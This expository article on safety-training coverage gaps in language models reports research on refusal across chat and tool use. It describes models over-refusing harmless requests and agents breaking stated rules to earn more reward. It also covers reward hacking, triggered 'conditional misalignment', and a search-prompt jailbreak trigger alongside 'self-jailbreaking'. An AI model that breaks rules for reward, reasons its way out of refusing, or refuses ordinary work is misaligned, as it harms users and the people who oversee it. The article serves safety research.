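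So training without tools can affect what a model does with them. Some harmful calls remained, so the transfer was incomplete, and each version had only one training run. The tool also only read pages, and declining to fetch a page may be closer to an ordinary text refusal than declining to send a letter or make a payment.

An auditor has to grade both the tool calls and the text, because checking only one misses failures. Before any retraining, 33.6% of the harmful calls came with a written refusal, so grading only the text would have missed them. Mistral 7B fetched the page for only 7.8% of the harmful requests, but it gave a harmful answer without fetching anything for another 59.5%, which counting only calls would have missed.

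Adding examples with tools to safety training has produced large improvements. Zhang and colleagues generated harmful and harmless tasks from common sequences of actions, such as searching for information, managing files and sending messages. They paired the harmful tasks with refusals and the harmless ones with completed work, then trained three open models on the resulting 18,749 examples.

| Model | Harmful tasks refused, before | Harmful tasks refused, after | Harmless tasks refused, before | Harmless tasks refused, after |
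|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B | 0% | 79.5% | 0% | 2.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 21.6% | 85.8% | 0% | 5.7% |
| Functionary Small v3.2 | 52.8% | 88.6% | 0.6% | 12.5% |

The models were tested on AgentHarm, so their gains were not limited to prompts from the training generator. An instruction to refuse harmful requests raised Ministral's refusal rate only from 0% to 0.6%, which suggests that a reminder was not enough. But the researchers compared their training with prompting methods, not with training on an equal number of chat refusals, so the gains could come partly from training on more refusals of any sort. The WildJailbreak ablation included that kind of comparison for direct and disguised requests.

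### Later training can weaken refusal

Adequate safety training can also lose some of its effect when a model later learns to use tools. In *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning*, Yang, Padarha and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to teach Qwen and Llama models to answer factual questions with a search tool. The questions were harmless, and the reward depended mainly on whether the final answer was correct.

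When asked for something harmful, the trained models scored within about one point of the originals on refusal. They often turned the request into a harmless search, for example by looking up the legal consequences of money laundering. But they were less safe than the originals when the researchers prompted the models to search before they could refuse, for instance by asking them to begin with "I need to search for more information". In one example, the original Qwen model made a safe search and stopped, while the trained model made three harmful searches, each about a different step in laundering money. Search safety, a score based on how harmless the queries were, was up to 68.6% lower in the trained Qwen models than in the originals.

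This trigger resembles the dictated openings in *Jailbroken*, so competing objectives are a plausible cause. Rewarding correct answers encourages the model to make searches that closely match the question, while its earlier safety training encourages it to change a harmful question into a safe one. Openings such as "Sure, I can help with that" did less damage than the search triggers, so starting with agreement does not fully explain the effect.

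Yang and colleagues repaired much of the damage without adding harmful requests to the reinforcement learning data. They identified an internal signal associated with harmful searches and penalised the model when its searches moved towards that signal. This restored search safety to the original models' level within 200 training steps and kept the gains in question answering. The repair still depended on harmful requests, however, because they had used them to find the signal.

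Chat training can fail to remove bad behaviour that a model learned from other kinds of data. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) first trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 to write insecure code without warning the user, which earlier research had shown can cause bad behaviour unrelated to programming, such as praise for Nazis. They then trained the models on up to 10,000 ordinary conversations with a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. After this, the models could appear well behaved on standard questions but still give bad answers to prompts that resembled the coding data.

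The same effect appeared in models trained on a mix of the two kinds of data. When insecure code made up 20% of the mix and a system prompt asked for the answer inside a Python template, GPT-4o gave bad answers 22.3% of the time and GPT-4.1 did so 31.2% of the time. Without the template, the rates stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1, even when insecure code made up as much as 90% of the mix. The questions were the same, so a developer who tested only in chat would have missed most of the problem.

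These experiments deliberately add bad data, and their chat examples come from the helpful part of HH-RLHF, not from refusals of harmful requests, so they don't show that training on refusals would fail in the same way. Dubiński and colleagues cite a more realistic precedent, Anthropic's November 2025 study of reward hacking, in which a model learns to earn a high score by exploiting flaws in a task. That study also found context-dependent misbehaviour after further training with human feedback.

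Anthropic has used a different remedy, inoculation prompting, in training its own models. The developer tells the model during training that the exploit is acceptable, so that it doesn't learn to see itself as behaving badly. In Dubiński and colleagues' smaller experiments, this prevented bad answers to ordinary questions, but prompts that resembled the training instruction could still bring them back. Those prompts had a weaker effect when models trained on their own answers or on examples with written reasoning.

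### Learned limits can carry over to new tasks

A November 2026 result is more encouraging about generalisation between tasks with tools. In *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, Shen (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model in simulated workplaces where breaking a stated rule could earn it more reward. In one task, an agent could finish more work by exceeding its limit on calls to an outside service. Shen trained one version of the model only on the reward for the work and another with a fixed penalty for any violation.

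On tasks of the kind used in training, the original model finished the work without breaking a rule in 72.9% of attempts. That rate fell to 25.0% after training on the work reward alone, but was 91.7% after training with both the work reward and the penalty. The model trained with the penalty usually used a larger allowance when it had permission, so it had not simply learned to avoid the outside service.

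Shen then tested both versions on 32 new tasks with a different kind of rule. The agent had to release a piece of work with valid evidence and approval, but the requirements changed during the task. For example, the owner might revise the checking rules after the work had passed, which made the old report invalid. The version trained with the penalty finished safely in 89.1% of attempts, compared with 53.1% for the version trained on the work alone. Both versions completed all the work, so the safer one did not gain its advantage by doing less.

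Training on resource limits therefore helped on tasks with rules about evidence and approval, although it included no such tasks. In a harder set of tasks, where an approval itself created new requirements, safe completion rose from 27.1% to 62.5%. Part of each gap may exist because training on the work reward alone had harmed the model, making it much worse on the original tasks.

The result is evidence against the idea that every setting with tools needs its own safety examples. But the model was both trained and tested in settings with tools, so the experiment doesn't test transfer from chat. It also concerns an agent that breaks a stated rule to do more of a legitimate job. With the letter to flat 4, the job itself is harmful, and the assistant has to recognise that from the conversation because no rule forbids it.

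## Adding missing contexts without refusing ordinary requests

A developer who has found a coverage gap can add examples from the missing context, or train the model on something more general and hope it carries over to that context. Both remedies can make the model refuse too much. If the letting agency's assistant learned to decline every letter that mentions the council, it would avoid writing forged letters from the council but fail at much of the agency's ordinary work.

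### Where the new examples come from

Real cases contain the wording, order and incidental detail that people with harmful aims use. When OpenAI released its GPT-Live voice models in July 2026, it built new safety tests around how people speak to a voice model, based on what it had observed with its older voice mode. Developers could draw training examples from similar records of use. But a new product has no such records, and developers can collect only the misuse that someone noticed.

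Generating examples works even for contexts with few known cases. The usual problem is quality, because a model may lose a request's harmful aim while disguising it. *WILDTEAMING at Scale* used two classifiers to discard prompts that had drifted off topic or become low-risk. These filters cut the average number of attempts needed for a successful attack on the open model Vicuna from 3.64 to 2.46, which implies that many of the unfiltered prompts were ineffective. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) stayed closer to real material by having a model rewrite web pages that classifiers had rated as seriously harmful. Each page became a conversation in which the assistant declines a harmful request and explains why.

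Adding a new context to existing requests often takes less work than writing new ones. Anthropic did this when it added tool definitions and system prompts to its chat prompts. Because the harmful aim stays the same, the old and new versions also form a matched test of whether the context changes the model's response. But the wording of the request stays the same too. A developer could paste the direct request for a forged letter into a session with email access and count it as a tool-use example, even though the model could decline based on the word "forge" alone, without using anything else in the session.

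Copying safety training into other languages can fail. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues trained three open models to copy the refusals of OpenAI's o1-mini, hoping to make them resist jailbreaks in many languages, but the training made them less safe. BlueDot's *Multilingual Safety Alignment Is Not "Just Translate the Prompt"* describes a small experiment with a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model in which translating the prompts was not enough. It also mattered whether the reasoning in the training responses was in the new language.

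The remaining option is to teach principles, as Anthropic did with its ethical advice in chat. Maini and colleagues rewrote their refusal conversations as educational articles, so that the moral lesson would not depend on a chat format. Their 1.7-billion-parameter model complied with 8.4% of harmful requests, compared with 38.8% without their safety measures. They had also filtered and rewritten much of the pretraining data, so the articles account for only part of the difference. Teaching principles suits contexts that nobody has thought of, because it doesn't require examples from them. But without those examples, the developer can't tell from the data where the lesson will stop working.

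### Deliberative alignment

Deliberative alignment, which OpenAI introduced with its o1 models in December 2024, teaches a model the text of the safety rules. OpenAI argues that a model trained only on labelled examples has to infer the rule from them, which takes a lot of data and can leave the boundary in the wrong place. A model taught the rule itself could apply it in contexts the examples left out.

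OpenAI first trains a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data. A reward model that is given the safety rules then filters out poor demonstrations from a set written with access to those rules but stored without them. OpenAI fine-tunes the reasoning model on the remaining demonstrations, then trains it with reinforcement learning, using the same reward model to score its answers.

OpenAI reported that o1 was better than GPT-4o at both refusing jailbreaks and answering harmless prompts, and that the training generalised strongly to unfamiliar situations. The comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the method, because o1 was also much better at reasoning. Later work has found limits. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) studies smaller models that learned this kind of reasoning from stronger ones, and attributes their remaining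 unsafe behaviour to the base model. *Self-Jailbreaking* finds that after further training on harmless mathematics or programming, reasoning models can reason their way out of refusing, sometimes by assuming without evidence that the user has a good reason for asking. Such a model might assume that the council had authorised the letter to flat 4.

### Safe completions

OpenAI's next method, safe completions, relies less on judging the user's intention. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* illustrates the problem with judging intention using two prompts that ask for the same technical details about setting off a pyrotechnic charge remotely. OpenAI's o3, trained to refuse, answered the prompt that read like an engineering question and refused the one with more suspicious wording.

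The fine-tuning stage resembles deliberative alignment, but the model learns to choose among three responses: a full answer, a general answer without usable detail, or a refusal that gives a reason and suggests alternatives. In reinforcement learning, each answer gets a safety score s and a helpfulness score h, both between 0 and 1. The reward is

reward = h × s.

If the assistant forges the council letter, the answer may be very helpful to the employee, but with s = 0 its reward is 0. A bare refusal with s = 1 and h = 0.1 gets a reward of 0.1. Declining and offering a lawful notice might have s = 1 and h = 0.7, for a reward of 0.7, because the helpfulness score counts useful alternatives as well as direct help.

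OpenAI compared two versions of a model that differed only in whether their safety training used refusals or safe completions. On about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT, safe completions improved safety where the user's purpose was ambiguous. Overall safety was similar for openly malicious prompts, with a small decline for requests about illegal activity. Human raters also compared the two versions' answers to 2,000 prompts about illegal activity. They rated 90% of the safe completions as safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained version's answers. They found the safe completion more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the other answer more helpful in 30%.

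GPT-5 Thinking's failures were also less serious than o3's. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of its unsafe answers posed a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. The two models differ in many ways besides their safety training, so this result is weaker evidence about the method than the controlled comparison is.

A model that withholds dangerous details from everyone needs fewer examples of disguised requests. But the 2025 procedure scored only the prompt and the final response, so an assistant could have sent the letter and still earned a high reward for a polite message afterward. OpenAI has since reported that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, handles harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol when it works with tools. OpenAI says the model also refuses fewer harmless requests, and that the improvement extends to serious cases where the danger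 comes from the wider context. OpenAI did not specify in its summary which part of the training produced these gains.

Users also tend to prefer partial help to a flat refusal. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 480 people to rate 3,840 answers. Giving general information without usable detail reduced negative reactions by more than half compared with flat refusals. The nine models they studied rarely answered this way, and reward models undervalued such answers. However, these partial answers were deliberately vague and did not mention that anything was withheld, whereas a safe completion can do so openly. Participants liked full compliance best even when their assigned motive was malicious, so user satisfaction is a poor measure of safety.

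### How researchers measure over-refusal

When a model refuses a harmless request, the cause is often a word that sounds dangerous. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", which asks how to stop a computer program. XSTest, one of the standard tests, checks whether a model answers 250 harmless prompts that resemble unsafe ones and refuses 200 that are unsafe. Testers need both scores, because a model that never refuses would do perfectly on the harmless prompts. They also need to judge the content of the answers, since a model that doesn't refuse has not necessarily complied, as *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) points out.

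OR-Bench applies the same idea on a larger scale with automatically generated prompts. Its hard version contains harmless prompts that safety-trained models tend to refuse, so a high refusal rate on it doesn't mean that a model refuses ordinary users equally often.

General ability tests can miss over-refusal. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) examined two defences against jailbreaks, Self-Reminder and RPO. With either one, the model refused fewer than 1% of ordinary science, mathematics and programming questions on average. On XSTest, which is designed to measure over-refusal, the refusal rate rose by 8.3 percentage points with Self-Reminder and 16.1 with RPO.

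Older over-refusal tests may be too easy for current models. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) gave six models 7,664 prompts from ten public collections and found the classic over-refusal tests close to saturated. XSTest and OR-Bench also consist of short standalone prompts, so a good score doesn't show whether a model will send a legitimate letter at the end of a working session.

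### Why harmful examples need harmless look-alikes

A standard test can miss a large increase in refusals of harmless prompts. In *WILDTEAMING at Scale*, a model trained only on the harmful parts of the WildJailbreak dataset refused 136 of 250 harmless prompts that looked like jailbreaks (54.4%). A model trained on the full mix, which included harmless prompts of the same kind, refused 4 (1.6%). On the harmless prompts in XSTest, a standard test, the two models refused 25 (10.0%) and 22 (8.8%).

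The over-refusal appeared in the context that the developer had added. A model trained only on disguised harmful requests refused more than half of the harmless jailbreak-like prompts, while a model trained only on direct harmful requests refused 2.0% of them. The model trained on disguised requests did no worse than the other on XSTest.

*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* suggests that models may wrongly refuse harmless requests because they also learn to associate refusal with the harmless wording in harmful training requests. When researchers removed the openly harmful words from those training requests, the remaining wording was closer, in the model's internal activity, to the harmless requests it refused than to the harmless requests it answered. If a developer trained the letting agency's assistant only on requests for forged letters, "council", "tenant" and "flat" could all become reasons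 to refuse.

Each new harmful context therefore needs harmless examples with the same setting, length, tools and style. For the letter to flat 4, a harmless example could be a session that discusses the same late rent and ends with a lawful notice under the agency's own heading. General harmless chat would not show the model which requests it should still answer in this context.

### Which part of a refusal causes the problem

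The wording of the refusals also matters. Liu and colleagues varied only the amount of safety data, but in September 2026, Kim and Kim tested the wording in *Refuse without Refusal*. They kept the same 256 harmful requests and changed only the responses, which they split into a stock statement, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", and the reasons for refusing. They trained four base models on each version, along with 1,024 general examples.

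The table shows the share of harmless XSTest prompts that two of the models answered properly and the share of harmful requests from the MaliciousInstruct test that they fulfilled.

| Refusals in the training data | Llama 3.1 8B, harmless answered | Llama 3.1 8B, harmful fulfilled | Mistral 7B, harmless answered | Mistral 7B, harmful fulfilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock statement, then reasons | 39% | 2% | 49% | 0% |
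| Stock statement only | 48% | 2% | 56% | 1% |
| Reasons only | 71% | 6% | 75% | 6% |
| Reasons in general terms | 66% | 2% | 69% | 3% |
| Reasons that name the request | 80% | 5% | 83% | 8% |

Removing the stock statement greatly reduced over-refusal, and naming the requested action in the reasons reduced it further. Kim and Kim describe safety as comparable across the versions, which fits their four jailbreak tests, where average compliance was about the same with and without the stock statement. But on the direct requests in the table, the version that refused the fewest harmless prompts fulfilled 3 to 8 percentage points more harmful requests than the version with the stock statement and reasons.

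A fixed opening seems to make the model refuse more harmless requests, even when the opening itself isn't a refusal. Putting "Thank you for asking!" before the reasons reduced the share of harmless XSTest prompts that Llama answered from 71% to 44%. Using 15 different refusal statements was better than using one, but still worse than giving only reasons. This is probably because a shared opening lets the model learn to link alarming words directly to the start of a refusal.

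Kim and Kim tested this by adding the stock statement only to training responses whose request contained a chosen word, such as "shoot". Llama then answered 72% of harmless prompts containing "shoot", down from 88%. The result was less clear for "money". The rate fell from 60% to 36% when "money" was the chosen word, but it also fell to 42% when the chosen word was any of the other four. Each rate comes from 50 prompts, so the difference between 42% and 36% is three prompts. All the models were small and had little other fine-tuning, so a large production model might depend less on these shortcuts.

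### Drawing a boundary within a topic

Political persuasion is a difficult case because harmful and harmless requests share a subject. A civics tutor may need to refuse to write targeted propaganda about an election but still explain that election. In September 2026, López-Ávila and colleagues reported training the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 to refuse political manipulation. After training on refusals alone, unsafe answers on three general safety tests fell from 26.26% to 0.14%, but the refusal rate on XSTest prompts, which sound alarming but are harmless, rose from 2% to 74%. The drop in unsafe answers is therefore hard to attribute to better judgement about harm.

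They then wrote pairs of requests on the same political subject, one harmful and one harmless. In a separate comparison, they added about 5,000 of the harmless requests to the training data and tested the model on 1,539 new pairs. Refusals of harmless requests fell from 32.94% to 4.16%, but refusals of harmful ones also fell, from 91.88% to 87.72%. The model therefore wrongly refused 443 fewer harmless requests and failed to refuse 64 more harmful ones. Whether this is an overall improvement depends on how often people make each kind of request and how much harm the extra answers could do.

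When López-Ávila and colleagues replaced harmless responses from an outside dataset with checked responses from the model itself, over-refusal on XSTest fell from 15.2% to 5.2%, while unsafe answers rose modestly. The replacement changed both the source of the responses and whether anyone checked them, so the result doesn't show which mattered more. The main experiments cover one topic and one model, and the researchers had not fully checked for near-duplicates between the training and test sources.

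### Dividing 1,000 new examples

In the invented audit with four contexts, tool use accounted for 12.5% of harmful requests but 45% of failures. Suppose the training set has 10,000 examples and the developer can add 1,000 more harmful requests, each paired with a similar but harmless one. One plan distributes the new pairs according to how often harmful requests arise in each context, and another according to how many failures occur there.

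To compare the plans, the developer has to assume how failure falls as data grows. Here, a context with n examples that receives a more has a new compliance rate of

new rate = old rate × √(n ÷ (n + a)).

Under this rule, halving a context's failure rate takes four times as many examples. Failures in the table are per 1,000 harmful requests and are rounded.

| Context | Examples now | Added by frequency | Added by failures | Failures now | Failures after adding by frequency | Failures after adding by failures |
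|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct chat | 8,600 | 450 | 54 | 4.5 | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| Framed request | 900 | 250 | 241 | 20 | 17.7 | 17.8 |
| Long conversation | 400 | 175 | 253 | 21 | 17.5 | 16.4 |
| Tool use | 100 | 125 | 452 | 37.5 | 25.0 | 16.0 |
| All contexts | 10,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 83 | 64.6 | 54.6 |

Dividing the examples among contexts by frequency cuts failures by 22%, and dividing them by failures cuts failures by 34%. Dividing by frequency puts 450 examples in direct chat, where they prevent about 0.1 failures per 1,000 requests. The best possible division under the same rule leaves 53.5 failures, and dividing by failures comes close to that. Using all 1,000 examples for tool use would leave 56.8 failures.

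Tool-use examples probably cost more to make, since each needs a working session instead of a single message. But at the start, one new tool-use example prevents about seven times as many failures as one new long conversation and 17 times as many as one framed request, so it would be worth making even if it cost several times as much.

These numbers depend on the rule's assumption that new examples help only their own context. That may be wrong, since disguised examples in WildJailbreak also reduced failures on direct requests. The rule also assumes that more data can eventually remove every failure, which may be wrong too. If pressure to complete the task kept the tool-use failure rate from falling below 20%, the plans would leave 72.9 and 69.0 failures, and most of the advantage would disappear. If the tool-use examples had no effect, the plans would be almost equal, at 77.1 and 76.2.

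The square root is also a guess. *WILDTEAMING at Scale* found that 2,000 safety examples produced a significant improvement, but returns clearly diminished after that, and it took up to 60,000 to get satisfactory answers more than 95% of the time. The past-tense experiment improved much faster, with only a few hundred examples. A developer can estimate how much more examples help with a particular gap by training on a quarter, then half, then all of the new ones.

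### Checking that the repair worked

To test the repair, the developer needs fresh cases from the repaired context, preferably from people or a generator not involved in producing the training examples. If the plan based on failures worked as predicted, the tool-use compliance rate would fall from 30% to 12.8%. With 200 requests, the measured rate would have a margin of error of about five percentage points either way, which is precise enough to confirm a large improvement but not to compare two repairs with similar effects.

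Cases that the old model failed are useful for training, but testing on them can exaggerate the improvement. Answers vary from one attempt to the next, so a set chosen from recorded failures will include some that the model failed by chance, and even an unchanged model would do better on a second attempt. The developer should therefore run both the old and new models on the same cases several times.

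Tests in held-out contexts show whether what the model learned extends beyond the repaired context, and harmless requests from the repaired context show whether it now refuses ordinary work. Samples of later production traffic can reveal problems that these tests missed. The developer should label the requests as well as the answers, and check whether harmful requests increase in other contexts as people find that their old approach no longer works.

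Training on the test requests hides a gap without closing it. Suppose that half of the 200 tool-use test requests ended up in the training data. The model might then fulfil 2% of those and 25% of the rest. The overall rate would be 13.5%, close to the 12.8% expected from a successful repair, even though the model would still fulfil a quarter of the requests it had not seen.

Training data can also overlap with a test in less obvious ways. *WILDTEAMING at Scale* modelled its harmless direct prompts on XSTest's categories, so XSTest is not a fully independent test of models trained on those prompts. A developer who keeps adjusting the data until a test score improves can also overfit to the test without training on its prompts. Keeping one set of cases unused until the final check helps, as does recording when each test was written. On 9 September 2026, OpenAI updated the GPT-6 Astra system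 card to clarify which tests of alignment generalisation it had constructed after training. It added that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

### Contexts that nobody has listed

One objection to this procedure is that nobody can list every context. People find new ways to disguise harmful requests and products gain new tools, so even a careful audit will soon be out of date. Training on principles helps, but experiments have found both strong and weak transfer, and there is no reliable way to predict how well the training will transfer to a new context.

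The usual reply is that the model shouldn't have to prevent every failure by itself. OpenAI trains its models to refuse harmful requests, runs classifiers across the whole system, detects misuse afterward, and acts against the people responsible. Its GPT-5.6 safeguards include classifiers that check the model's internal activity for signs of cyber abuse. In voice conversations, an OpenAI monitor can interrupt a response or, in higher-risk cases, end the call.

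This protection works best if the classifiers catch what the model misses. In the invented example, 54.6 failures per 1,000 harmful requests remain after the repair. A classifier that caught 80% of them in every context would leave about 11. But classifiers learn from examples too, and the guard model Feng and colleagues tested detected familiar failures much better than unfamiliar ones. If the classifier instead caught 95% of the failures in direct chat, 80% in framed requests, 60% in long conversations and 40% in tool use, about 20 would remain, nearly half of them involving tools.

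Classifiers can also block harmless requests. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* reports a detector that flagged 97% to 99% of unfamiliar harmful requests, but also 47% to 83% of the harmless prompts in OR-Bench's hard version. Reading the model's activity at the last word or word fragment of the request cut false alarms to 1% to 6%, but the detector then caught only 27% to 51% of the harmful requests. Safeguards outside the model therefore need harmless look-alike prompts as much as the model does.

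Detecting misuse afterwards avoids some of this trade-off, because a reviewer can examine the whole session before anyone loses access. It would come too late to help the tenant in flat 4, but the developer could add the session to the next training set, along with a harmless session from the same office.
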